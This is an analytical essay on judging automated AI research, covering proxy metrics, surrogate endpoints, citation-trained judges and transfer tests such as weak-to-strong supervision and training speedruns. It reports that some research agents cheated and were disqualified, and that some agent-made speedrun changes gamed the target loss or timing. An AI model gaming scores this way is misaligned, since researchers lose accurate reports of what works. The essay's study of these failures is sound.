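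Individual papers can also score well while the range of topics in their field narrows. Bisht and colleagues cite Hao and colleagues' analysis of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists using AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations. AI use was also associated with a 4.6% drop in the range of topics studied. Scientists who adopt AI may differ from the rest in other ways, so AI may not account for all of these differences.

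Judging research by immediate results also undervalues new tools. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points out that great advances have often depended on new ways of observing, such as the microscope or DNA sequencing. Existing AI systems are scored on how well they choose from a small set of experiments that people have defined for them. Designing an instrument that makes a new kind of experiment possible would not raise that score, and might even count as a waste of the budget, since most of the benefit goes to people who use the instrument later.

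A metric that rewards improvement gives no credit for a negative result, however useful. AI systems also seem unlikely to look for negative results. Human authors rarely hypothesize that an effect is absent, but Bao and colleagues found that all 26 models they tested proposed such hypotheses much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the human authors had proposed one, none of the models did.

If evaluators gave credit for every failed experiment, a system could collect credit by running bad ones. As King notes, a negative result is informative only if the experiment was good enough to detect the effect. Evaluators would therefore need to check each experiment's sensitivity, which is harder than reading a score but doesn't take years.

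A different test could also soon help in judging explanations. King argues that one deep, general explanation may contribute more than hundreds of narrow optimisations, even though only the optimisations would score points on a benchmark. King proposes testing whether scientists who have read the explanation can make predictions or solve problems that they couldn't before. Researchers could do this in an ordinary controlled study within weeks. The study would show whether the explanation helps the participants, but not whether it will later reorganise a field.

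### The reply that every evaluation uses proxies

Defenders of quick scores can reply that nobody measures what they care about directly. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the examples of colleges that use graduation as a stand-in for academic success and hospitals that use readmissions for quality of care. Both measures are imperfect, but the institutions would probably do worse with no numbers at all. On this view, whether the mismatch is structural matters less than how strongly quick scores correlate with long-term scientific value.

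Some early metrics are very good guides to decisions. *PROXIMA* (2026) examines online experiments, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different users. Across two public datasets and 80 simulated experiments, an average of 98.4% of decisions based on early user engagement matched those of an oracle that knows the right answer. Good decisions depended mainly on whether the early metric pointed in the right direction, and less on the size of the correlation.

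The table uses the earlier normal model to show what different correlations would mean for research. Its last column gives the chance that the higher-scoring of two randomly chosen candidates is also the more valuable.

| Correlation between score and value | Expected value, best of 100 | Expected value, best of 10,000 | Higher scorer is more valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 53% |
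| 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.16 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.93 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 3.47 | 86% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the score picks the better of two candidates only somewhat more often than a coin toss would, though it is still worth having. The table also suggests that money is better spent on improving the metric than on testing more candidates. Raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.5 and testing 100 candidates gives a better winner than testing 10,000 with the old metric.

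The reply is right that the size of the correlation matters more than the label. But an online company can estimate that correlation from many finished experiments, because its long-term outcomes arrive within months. Few outputs of automated research systems are old enough for anyone to know their lasting value. Estimates from older human research exist, but they may not apply to systems that produce thousands of candidates and optimise for the score.

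Measuring a correlation of about 0.3 to within 0.1 either way would take a little over 300 research outputs with known outcomes. The sample would also have to include work that scored badly. A laboratory that followed only its top-scoring 1% would find a correlation of about 0.1, and might abandon a metric that had helped it find those candidates.

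## The view that future impact can be predicted now

People who hold this view accept that lasting value takes years to show, but they think evaluators can often estimate it sooner. Millions of papers are old enough that their impact can be looked up. A model could learn from them which features tend to precede heavy use, then look for those features in new work. Developers would get a score about as quickly as they can measure a benchmark gain, and the score would bear some relation to the work's impact over the next ten years.

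Medical statisticians and economists have worked on the same problem for decades, because they often have to choose a treatment or policy before its long-term effects appear.

### When an early measurement can replace a late one

A surrogate is an early measurement used, with a statistical model, to predict a late outcome. In a cancer trial the outcome that matters may be how long patients live, and doctors may use the shrinking of tumours as a surrogate. It seems natural to accept any surrogate that correlates well with the outcome, but Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a stricter criterion. Once doctors know the surrogate, learning which treatment a patient received should add nothing to their prediction of the outcome. With S for the surrogate, W for the treatment and Y for the outcome, this means

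P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Tumour shrinkage meets the criterion only if the treatments affect survival through the tumour alone. If one drug also has side effects that kill some patients, two patients with the same shrinkage have different chances of survival depending on their drug. Shrinkage may still correlate with survival among the patients on each drug, but it could lead doctors to choose the wrong drug. A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure may be a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but Prentice thinks it unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol.

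For automated research, the "treatment" is the system that produced a paper. If the surrogate is reuse in the first year, Prentice's criterion requires that papers with the same amount of early reuse have the same prospects whichever system wrote them. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's criteria are not straightforward to verify. Checking them directly requires data on the treatment, the surrogate and the late outcome for the same cases, but people use surrogates because they don't have the late outcome.

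Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, get around the missing outcome by combining two sets of data. A new experiment supplies the treatment and several early measurements. An older dataset supplies the same early measurements and the late outcome. The method has three steps:

1. In the older data, fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements S and background facts X. Its prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the surrogate index.
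2. Compute the index for everyone in the new experiment.
3. Subtract the untreated group's average from the treated group's average.

The difference equals the true long-term effect if three assumptions hold. The treatment must be as good as random given the background facts. Prentice's criterion must hold for the early measurements taken together. And the two datasets must be comparable, so that the same early measurements are followed by the same late outcomes in both. It is impossible to tell from the two datasets alone whether these assumptions are true.

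Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s job-training programme in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme had raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over that time. They set aside Riverside's late results and built the index from 13,725 people in three other places. With six quarters of early data, the index gave an estimate of 6.1 points, while assuming that the average effect over those quarters would last gave 11.7. With only one quarter of data, the index gave 1.1, so the method can be used too early. The case was also favourable, because early employment and earnings are part of the outcome they were used to predict.

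Their example of a failure is a clickbait advertisement. If past advertisements were informative, people who clicked often went on to buy. People click on a clickbait advertisement without being interested in the product, so an index based on clicks predicts sales that don't happen. Adding the time people spend on the website to the index would probably reduce the error.

### A worked example with early reuse

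Suppose past papers averaged 100 citations over ten years if other projects reused their code at least ten times in the first year, and 10 citations if not. If 20% of the papers from a laboratory's old research system reach ten reuses in their first year, the forecast is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10 = 28 citations per paper. If 40% of a new system's papers do, its forecast is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46.

Suppose that the extra reuse came from promotion, and that the new system's reused papers average only 40 citations. The average across all its papers is then 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 10 = 22 citations, so the laboratory loses 6 citations per paper instead of gaining the 18 it expected.

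Promotion alone would not do that much damage. If the good 20% of papers were as good as before and the promoted 20% were ordinary papers worth 10 citations each, reused papers would average 55 and the overall average would stay at 28. For reused papers to average 40, the good papers must have become worse, perhaps because the system spent part of its budget on promotion instead of experiments.

Prentice's criterion fails in both of these cases because a reused paper's prospects depend on which system wrote it. In other cases, comparability can fail instead. For example, coding agents might have started to install software that nobody chose, making early reuse a weaker sign of later impact for every paper. The old system's reused papers would then also average 40.

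| What happened | Old system | New system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from past papers | 28 | 46 | +18 |
| Promotion adds reuse to ordinary papers | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| Promotion also takes effort from research | 28 | 22 | −6 |
| Early reuse means less for everyone | 16 | 22 | +6 |

The new system's reused papers average 40 citations in both of the last two rows, but the laboratory should keep the old system in one case and switch in the other. To choose correctly, it would also have to know what happened to the old system's papers.

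*Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) recommends evaluating a surrogate before it replaces the real endpoint, and develops a way to do this across many trials. For automated research, this would require many comparisons between systems, each with ten years of follow-up. The first systems that wrote whole papers date from 2024, so nobody can complete one of these comparisons before 2034.

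### A judge trained on citations

Even first-year reuse takes a year to measure. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (first released in March 2026 and since revised), Tong, Li and colleagues try to predict a paper's impact from its title, abstract and date. They define "scientific taste" as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact. They define that potential as the total citations a paper can be expected to receive over all future years, and estimate it from the citations it has received so far.

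Raw citation counts favour old papers and large fields, so the team compared papers in pairs. From 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, it formed 720,341 pairs, each from the same subfield and about the same time. A pair qualified only if the gap was at least 8 citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A paper with 20 citations could be paired with one that had 12, but a paper with 40 could not be paired with one that had 30, because the gap is only 25% of 40. Physics supplied 83% of the pairs and computer science about 10%.

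The team then used reinforcement learning to train language models to pick the more cited paper in each pair. The resulting model, Scientific Judge, writes out its reasoning before it chooses, but the reward depended only on the choice, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In one test case, Scientific Judge correctly chose a paper on a training algorithm over one on producing training data, giving as one reason that algorithms stay useful for longer.

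The main test used 1,000 pairs with wider gaps, of at least 32 citations and at least 50%. The judge was given each pair in both orders and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The version with 30 billion parameters scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training, and a difference of 1.1 points on 1,000 pairs could easily be chance. GPT-5.4 did better in computer science, while the trained judge did better in physics, the source of most of its training pairs. With this training, a laboratory can get similar accuracy from a fairly small model that it runs itself.

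Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on papers from 2025, using citation counts from July 2026, to rule out the possibility that it had simply memorized which papers became famous. It scored 83.1%. Its base model was released in July 2025, so it cannot have been trained on papers from that autumn. On the 194 pairs from September to December, the judge still scored 81.4%.

| Test of the 30B judge | Pairs | Before training | After training |
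|---|---|---|---|
| Main citation test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Conference reviewers' ratings | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The judge also improved on measures other than citations, but these gains are harder to interpret. The conference pairs match submissions from the top tenth of reviewers' ratings with submissions from the bottom tenth, so they are fairly easy to judge. The attention scores come from Altmetric, which tracks mentions in places such as news and social media. A judge that also predicts these scores may have learned to recognise either good research or what people like to talk about. In biology, the gain is nine pairs.

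The other citation tests leave out close calls, but *MIRAI* (Li and Jacobson, 2026) covered the whole range. Its model, trained on citations recorded by 2021, predicted how often papers from early 2021 would be cited over the following five years. The model's ranking of the papers had a correlation of 0.62 with their actual ranking. Under the normal model used earlier for scores and value, that corresponds to picking the more cited of two random papers about 72% of the time. Some of this accuracy comes from recognising a paper's field, since Li and Jacobson did not adjust for field. They put more trust in PageRank, which gives extra weight to citations from highly cited papers. The correlation for PageRank was 0.47.

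These figures are correlations with citations, so they aren't directly comparable to the much lower 0.3 used earlier to illustrate a weak metric, which was a correlation with lasting value. If citations correlated with value at 0.5, and the forecast was related to value only through citations, the forecast's correlation with value would be 0.62 × 0.5, or about 0.3.

Some forecasts of "research success" predict only the results available at the end of a run. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model to predict which of two ideas would do better on a given benchmark. It was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. Such predictions could save a laboratory many experiments.

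### From judging ideas to proposing them

Tong and colleagues used a smaller version of their judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, which proposes research. It gets the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. It does this eight times, and the judge compares every idea with every other, 28 comparisons in all. An idea's reward is its win rate:

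reward = ideas beaten ÷ 7

An idea that beats five of the other seven therefore earns about 0.71. Since the reward is relative, the best of eight poor ideas can still earn a 1.

After training on 4,000 papers, Thinker's ideas beat those of its untrained version 81.5% of the time in a vote among three other language models, and 83.0% of the time for papers from later in the year. Training with an ordinary, untrained judge already produced win rates of 73.0% and 70.5%, so learning from citations accounted for only roughly 9 to 13 points of the improvement. Thinker also won 54.2% of its comparisons with three stronger models, up from 30.3% for the untrained version, though it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won.

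In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) criticise how Tong and colleagues trained their judge. The two papers in a pair usually have different goals, so a model can pick the winner from a popular topic or from phrases that hint at strong results. Kale and colleagues had a language model extract the goal and idea, but not the results, from about 100,000 computer science papers published between 2010 and 2024. They sorted the papers into five classes by citations per year, from about 0.3 or fewer to 40 or more.

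Their predictor put 48.0% of test papers in the correct class, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and was within one class for 90.6%. They then trained a generator to propose ideas that the predictor placed in high classes. Language models compared each idea with the published idea for the same goal, and by majority vote judged 51.66% of the generator's ideas impactful, up from 30.66% before any training. Training it only to imitate published ideas had lowered the figure to 26.61%. The results varied widely by judge, with GPT-4.1 judging 81.8% of the final generator's ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. All the judges ranked that generator first, so the direction of the change is more believable than its size.

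Kale and colleagues only partly fix the problem they identify. Each paper in their data supplies one idea for its own goal, so the predictor could do well just by learning which goals attract citations. Its 48.0% result therefore doesn't show that it can tell a good idea from a bad one for the same goal, which is what the generator requires. A better test would use several published approaches to the same problem.

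### Popularity, field size and fashion

The main objection to all of this work is that citations depend on popularity, field size and fashion as well as worth. Suppose 5,000 papers a year appear on one topic and 100 on another. A paper cited by 1% of the first group gets 50 citations a year, while a paper cited by 20% of the second gets 20. The second paper matters far more within its topic, but a system rewarded for citations would learn to write papers like the first. If many systems did so, the larger topic would grow, and its papers would get even more citations.

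Matching papers by subfield and date removes part of this bias. Tong and colleagues added two stricter tests. The first used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in a pair linked to the same computer science professor and drawn from the same subfield and the same three months. The second used 245 pairs on similar topics, measured by how closely their titles and abstracts matched. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the judge had learned to do more than recognise famous groups and broad topics.

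These controls don't account for every other influence on citations. Two papers linked to one professor can have different co-authors, and a large company may have publicised only one of them. Two papers with similar abstracts can differ in how fashionable their topics are, for instance if one applies a method to language models and the other applies it to an older kind of network. More fundamentally, the controls test how the judge predicts citations, not whether citations reflect a paper's worth. If researchers tend to cite catchy work too much, a judge that predicts citations perfectly will favour catchy work too.

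The generator is less protected than the judge against differences in topic size. Its instructions let it move to other tasks and domains, so the eight ideas it writes may belong to topics of very different sizes. The judge then compares these ideas, although its training pairs always came from the same subfield. The starting papers were also highly cited papers from 2025, many presumably on topics that were already busy.

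Other researchers have begun to use Scientific Judge as a measure. Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, trained a model to write research proposals and used the judge to score their "predicted citation impact". The judge's choices matched those of human annotators in 76.7% of comparisons, close to the 80.0% at which the humans agreed with each other. When the team also rewarded the model for exploratory steps, its win rate for originality rose from 56.3% to 61.6%, and its win rate for predicted citations fell from 29.9% to 26.2%. The fall is small enough to be chance, but it is in the direction the objection implies. Using the judge this way also turns a forecast of long-term impact into one more immediate metric that developers can try to raise.

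*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) trains models on records of institutions' choices instead of citations. This avoids counting popularity among later authors, but editors, like reviewers, usually judge a paper before anyone has used it. Kale and colleagues suggest that future versions could include software adoption, reproducibility and clinical relevance. These would be closer to lasting value, but the data are much harder to collect for a million papers.

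Supporters of citation training can fairly say that the usual alternative, asking a language model whether an idea seems novel, doesn't use outcomes. That is a good argument for using predicted citations to decide which of a thousand ideas a person should read first. It is a weaker argument for using them as a training reward, because Goodhart's law then applies.

### Short records and untested ideas

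The citation records behind these predictions are often short. The 2025 papers on which Tong and colleagues tested their judge had about 7 to 19 months of citations, and even in the training data, papers from late 2024 had only about a year. For recent work, the judge therefore predicts early popularity, even though impact is defined over all future years. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential only after a slow start.

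Dividing citations by age, as Kale and colleagues do, doesn't solve this. A paper from 2010 that hardly anyone noticed until 2023, and that has since received 50 citations a year, would have about 150 citations over 16 years. Its average of 9.4 a year would put it in the middle class, although its current rate would put it in the top one.

Waiting for longer citation records limits the data to older papers. Li and Jacobson used five full years of citations, but in April 2026 the newest papers with records that long were from April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Both the topics and the writing of papers have changed since then. The first papers written entirely by AI systems won't have five-year records until 2029.

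Neither team carried out the ideas its generator proposed. One sample from Kale and colleagues describes a method for catching people who try to fool face recognition, for instance with a photograph. The text reports state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets with far fewer labelled examples, but nobody had run the method.

This matters because the judge learned from abstracts of finished papers, which usually describe ideas that had been tried and had worked. Suppose that such papers average 50 citations, and that a generated abstract reads the same as theirs. If only one in five generated ideas works, and the failures would get 2 citations each, the true expectation for the generated abstract is 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 2, or about 12 citations. Two identical abstracts would then have very different expected citations depending on whether they were generated or came from finished papers,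 which violates Prentice's criterion.

Tong and colleagues suggest that future work could carry out some of the ideas. It would help to choose half by the judge's ranking and half at random. A computer science laboratory could then find out within months whether the judge's choices work more often, even though their citations would take years to accumulate.

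## Whether gains measured at the end of a run hold up elsewhere

A gain transfers if it also appears with other data, with larger models or in real use. In machine learning, testing for transfer often takes only days, so researchers can learn something about a method's durability long before it is cited. A method that stops working as soon as the dataset changes is unlikely to help many people in five years.

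### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The most fully reported case is the April 2026 experiment by Wen and colleagues on weak supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker one. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. The main task was to pick which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, with many mistakes. The goal of each candidate method was to make the strong model perform as well as possible without using the correct answers.

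The score is the performance gap recovered, which runs from 0 (no better than the weak model) to 1 (as good as the strong model trained on the correct answers). Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and scored 0.23 at best, while the agents scored 0.97. If the weak model gets 60% right and the strong model 80%, those scores would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached a score of 0.97 in five days. Each had its own workspace, posted its findings to a shared forum and could copy the others' code. The agents could also submit predictions to the scoring server without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data used to choose between methods. The 0.97 is therefore the best of many attempts against the same hidden answers, and selecting by score tends to favour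 lucky attempts as well as good ones.

Some agents also cheated, in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, reports that the team disqualified the cheating entries it detected. Some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data kept working on test data from other sources, presumably because the same patterns were there too. This is a problem for anyone who relies on transfer tests.

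The agents' ideas also tended to narrow. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into 11 families and tracked their spread with Shannon entropy, which is higher when the agents' work is spread more evenly across more families. Agents that started without direction soon crowded into a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own outputs. They still scored almost three times as much as the two researchers, but far less than 0.97. Giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, kept the ideas varied and made progress much faster. Variety also matters for transfer, because if all nine agents use the same method and it depends on a quirk of the data, there is no other method to fall back on.

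### From chat to code and a production model

Wen and colleagues then applied the two best methods from the chat task to two tasks the agents had not worked on: judging whether solutions to mathematics problems are correct, and judging whether code is correct. They allowed themselves to retune the settings but not to change the methods. Finally, they tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training systems.

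| Method found on chat data | New setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best method (0.97 on chat) | Mathematics | 0.94 |
| Best method (0.97 on chat) | Code | 0.47 |
| Second-best method | Mathematics | 0.75 |
| Second-best method | Code | Made performance worse |
| Label-correcting method (0.78 on chat) | Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.5 points, within the noise |

The best method recovered only half as much of the gap on code as on chat, but still about twice as much as the best human-tuned method. The team traced the second-best method's failure on code to its heavy reliance on the strong model's guesses before any training, which were much less accurate for code than for mathematics.

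The two accounts differ on which method was tried on Sonnet 4. Anthropic says it was the agents' most effective one, but the technical report describes a different method, which had scored 0.78 on chat. This method uses both models' confidence to estimate how likely each of the weak model's labels is to be wrong, then corrects the labels and retrains. Its best configuration raised Sonnet 4's score on a held-out evaluation by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The 0.5 is a raw difference in evaluation score, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.78.

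Wen and colleagues suspect the problem came more from how they prompted the strong model than from a basic limit of the method. The method uses the strong model's own preferences to check the weak model's labels. They had the strong model answer just "A" or "B", and on the production data its preferences were too faint to correct much. Letting it reason before answering might have produced a stronger signal, but they didn't try that.

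That explanation is plausible, though one trial of one method can't settle much either way. But even if it is right, the method needed someone to find out what its success on small models depended on and recreate that on the large one. Wen and colleagues draw the same lesson from the code results, that the agents' ideas tend to exploit structure in the particular data and models they were found on.

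Small experiments can also rule out ideas that would have worked at scale. Methods based on reinforcement learning, or on putting examples in the prompt, mostly failed on the small models because those models weren't capable enough. Wen and colleagues think some might work on more capable ones. A transfer test would never reveal this, because only the methods that won in the small experiments are tested for transfer.

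### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026 Anthropic released a larger study, and one of its main questions was whether gains transfer. Claude agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, flattery and privacy violations, working on one kind at a time. The study typically measured each behaviour with three to five public benchmarks. The agents searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, trained a model, tested it and tried again.

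The measure this time was the share of the safety gap closed, which Anthropic defines in the full report as how much of the distance from its starting score to a perfect score a model has covered. A model that goes from 40% to 85% has closed 75% of the gap. The April study used a model trained on correct answers as its upper reference point instead of a perfect score, so the two sets of results aren't on the same scale.

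The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the behaviour. Anthropic rejected any method that damaged a set of other abilities, since a model can look safer just by refusing more requests. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than those the agents had used. For deception, the agents used Gemma 2 2B, which has a little over 2 billion parameters, so a model 4.7 times larger would still be small.

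On that task, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not test and revise their proposals, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. The comparison is therefore better evidence of the value of repeated feedback than of who has better ideas.

A separate trial used a production model from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model, before most of that model's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning solution used just over 2,000 training examples.

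This trial shows that the same way of working can succeed on both small and large models. Claude searched for solutions on the large model itself, so the trial doesn't show whether a method found on a small model carries over to a large one. In April, people had tried to transfer a finished method to a new model, but the method needed a signal that the new model didn't supply. An agent that can experiment on the target model can drop such a method and look for another.

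The August methods may also have transferred better because they were less new. On flattery, 98% of the agents' proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own unflattering answers. A technique that has already worked for other people is more likely to work in a new setting than a trick found on one dataset. Scoring each method on several benchmarks probably helped too, since it is harder to exploit the quirks of all of them. The study wasn't designed to separate these explanations.

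Anthropic did not test whether the improvements persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Developers often train a model further, for instance to write code or use a computer, and this changes the weights that the safety training adjusted. An improvement that held on every withheld benchmark could fade during that stage. Testing this would take more computing but no new ideas, since researchers could apply the method, continue with ordinary training, and measure the behaviour again. Anthropic also notes that accepted methods may have damaged abilities it didn't measure.

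### Speedruns

In a speedrun, people compete to train a model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Speedruns suit automated research because the score is a time or a number of training steps. They also suit tests of whether a gain transfers, because the same change can always be tried on a larger model.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy runs a contest as part of nanochat, an open-source project for training small chatbots. Entrants try to train a model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of 22 evaluations, in the least time on eight graphics processors. nanochat's *Leaderboard* requires a change to work on models with different numbers of layers, not only on the contest model.

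For example, the project processed about half a million tokens (pieces of text) in each training step, a figure Karpathy had tuned on a model with 12 layers. In February 2026, a model with 26 layers turned out to train better with about a million. Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a formula that calculates it from the number of layers, which could be used for the whole family of models.

In March, Karpathy used an agent called autoresearch to experiment on a 12-layer model. For each experiment, it edited the training code, ran a short trial and kept the change if it helped. Fortune (2026) reports that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 useful changes. Karpathy says the changes "easily translated" to a 24-layer model, where they cut training time from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or about 11%. Five repeat runs had an average score comfortably above GPT-2's. The gains clearly transferred, although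 both models are tiny by current standards.

Karpathy expects the leading laboratories to do the same on a larger scale. Agents would tune small models, and people or agents would then promote "the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". Suppose that one trial costs $1 on a small model, $100 on a medium one and $10,000 on a large one. Trying 700 ideas on the small model, the best 20 on the medium one and the best two on the large one costs $22,700. Trying all 700 on the large model would cost $7 million. The saving depends on the ideas ranking in roughly the same order on the small model as on the large one.

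Gains on a small model may be a poor guide to gains at larger scale. In an April analysis of another speedrun, METR (2026) cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the biggest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. On a small model, such an innovation may look no better than a minor settings change, and so may not make the top 20.

In the NanoGPT speedrun, another contest, entrants race to train a 124-million-parameter model until its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls to 3.28. In July, METR (2026) reported giving six AI models up to $10,000 and five days each to improve on a record of about 86 seconds. Because training times vary from run to run, METR repeated every solution that claimed progress at least 40 times. In these repeats, the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, while speed-ups of about 1% from GPT-5.5 and about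 1.5% from Opus 4.8 remained, which METR equates to one or two human contributions. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimates that a person needs roughly 16 hours for each 1% speed-up.

The contest's maintainer then reviewed the two models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. The acceptable ideas accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and half of GPT-5.5's, or speed-ups of roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. One of the rejected changes stops updating part of the model when the loss is within about 0.001 of the target. That saves time in a contest that ends at a fixed loss, but someone training a model for use has no such target. Even the acceptable changes were, in the maintainer's words, "less useful for helping out on other models", because most of them adjusted settings.

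A few changes were better. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the processors. This rewrite doesn't depend on the target loss, so it is more likely to help someone else. METR also started from code that was hard to improve, since people had been working on it for almost two years and it already included some AI-made improvements.

Timing tricks can inflate a result even more than luck. In a similar contest on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Claude Fable 5 appeared to cut training time by 22%. With the tricks removed and the code run 200 times, the improvement was 7.6%, enough for a new record of 1.83 seconds. The real gain came mainly from a method that had already worked elsewhere. The agent's code trained on shrunken images first and full-size ones later, which contestants had long done with larger images but not in the CIFAR-10 contest.

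The largest experiment of this kind is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the NanoGPT contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents started at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5, without internet access, got down to 2,726, closing 82% of the difference. To count, a solution had to meet the target on average over eight training runs with fixed random seeds, which kept lucky results out.

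None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, and Prime Intellect doesn't have much confidence that methods from such contests scale up or that anyone would use them to train real models. The runs also showed how quickly a real gain can become obsolete. Kimi K3 removed two mechanisms behind its own previous record after a new way of rescaling the numbers made them useless. Opus 5, on the other hand, set a new record with a setting it had already tested without success, because the rest of the code had changed.

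The strongest models in the experiment dealt with this by retesting old components after each improvement. In an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect removed components one at a time from a record-setting solution and saved about 20 more steps, because some of them had been hurting performance. Each component had presumably looked helpful when the agent added it.

### A thousand papers as test cases

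Speedruns cover a narrow part of AI research. In *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) try to cover much more of it with Scientist World, a collection of research tasks made from 1,000 AI papers and released in November 2026. AI agents reproduce each paper's method, write the task and its rules, and check each other's work, with no human review. A system given the task then tries to beat the reproduced method. Half of the measurements are hidden from the system, to expose methods that work well only on the visible half.

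Lu and colleagues tested leading models on ten of the tasks. The models beat the reproduced method in 84% of attempts when they could see it and build on it, and in 74% when they had to design a method from scratch. In ResearchGym, the early 2026 benchmark described at the start, only one of 15 runs from scratch beat even the older baselines. Models have improved a great deal since then, but the tasks are also different, so we can't tell from the two figures how much of the rise comes from better models.

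The 84% and 74% are weaker evidence of transfer than they may seem. A system's final score averages its visible and hidden results, so a method that gains 30 points on the visible half and loses 10 on the hidden half would finish 10 points ahead and count as a win. The share of attempts that won on the hidden half alone would be more informative.

The small size of the experiments is a bigger problem. The agents that build the tasks may shrink the experiments to save computing, and Lu and colleagues chose ten of the tasks that needed less of it. One task in the collection, about whether a common component of neural networks is necessary, uses a cut-down version of a standard image dataset. Many methods are meant for large models or large amounts of data, and such a method can lose on a small version of its problem but still be the better choice at full size. Running the winning methods at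 the papers' original scale would show how many still win.

Scientist World also tests whether training on some research problems helps with new ones. Lu and colleagues trained a small model to propose ideas, rewarding it for how well ideas had performed when carried out. They then tested it on ten papers it had not trained on, with the same stronger model implementing every idea. On a scale where 0 matches the paper's method and 100 is the typical size of a leading model's difference from it, the median idea scored 41 before training and 106 afterwards. The test was small, but it supports the argument for quick scores, because immediate rewards on some problems led to better proposals on others.

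### Why a gain that transfers may still not last

A transfer test rules out specific explanations for a gain. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds can show whether the gain was luck, testing on a new dataset can show whether the method exploited a quirk of the old one, and testing on a larger model can show whether the method helps only small ones. A method that passes one of these tests may still fail another. The second-best method in the weak-to-strong experiment did well on mathematics but harmed performance on code, so testing it only on mathematics would have made it seem general.

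Long-term value depends partly on settings that don't exist yet. Suppose a method saves 10% of training time by avoiding a wasteful step, and does so for every model and dataset anyone tries. If the next version of a standard software library removes that step for everyone, the method will save nothing, because training without it will be just as fast. Kimi K3's discarded mechanisms became redundant in the same way within a single run. Over five years, much larger changes are likely, including new hardware and new kinds of model.

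Whether a gain holds up elsewhere also depends on what other people choose to do. The NanoGPT speedrun shows that the size of a gain can be a poor guide to this. METR rated the changes behind the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Over that period, training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. Shallow and moderate changes, such as adopting a newly released library or tuning a setting, together made training about 21 times faster. Since speed-ups multiply, the deep changes and breakthroughs made it only about 1.5 times faster.

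Muon, a new optimiser (the part of the training code that decides how to adjust the model's weights), came from the contest's third record. Developers have since used it to train much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Another record made training 30% faster by switching to an existing library, so it added little to what other researchers could do.

METR reserves its top category, breakthrough, for new research that others have widely adopted, so nobody could have put Muon in that category on the day of the record. An early trial on a larger model could have shown that Muon was worth adopting, but not that other developers would adopt it.

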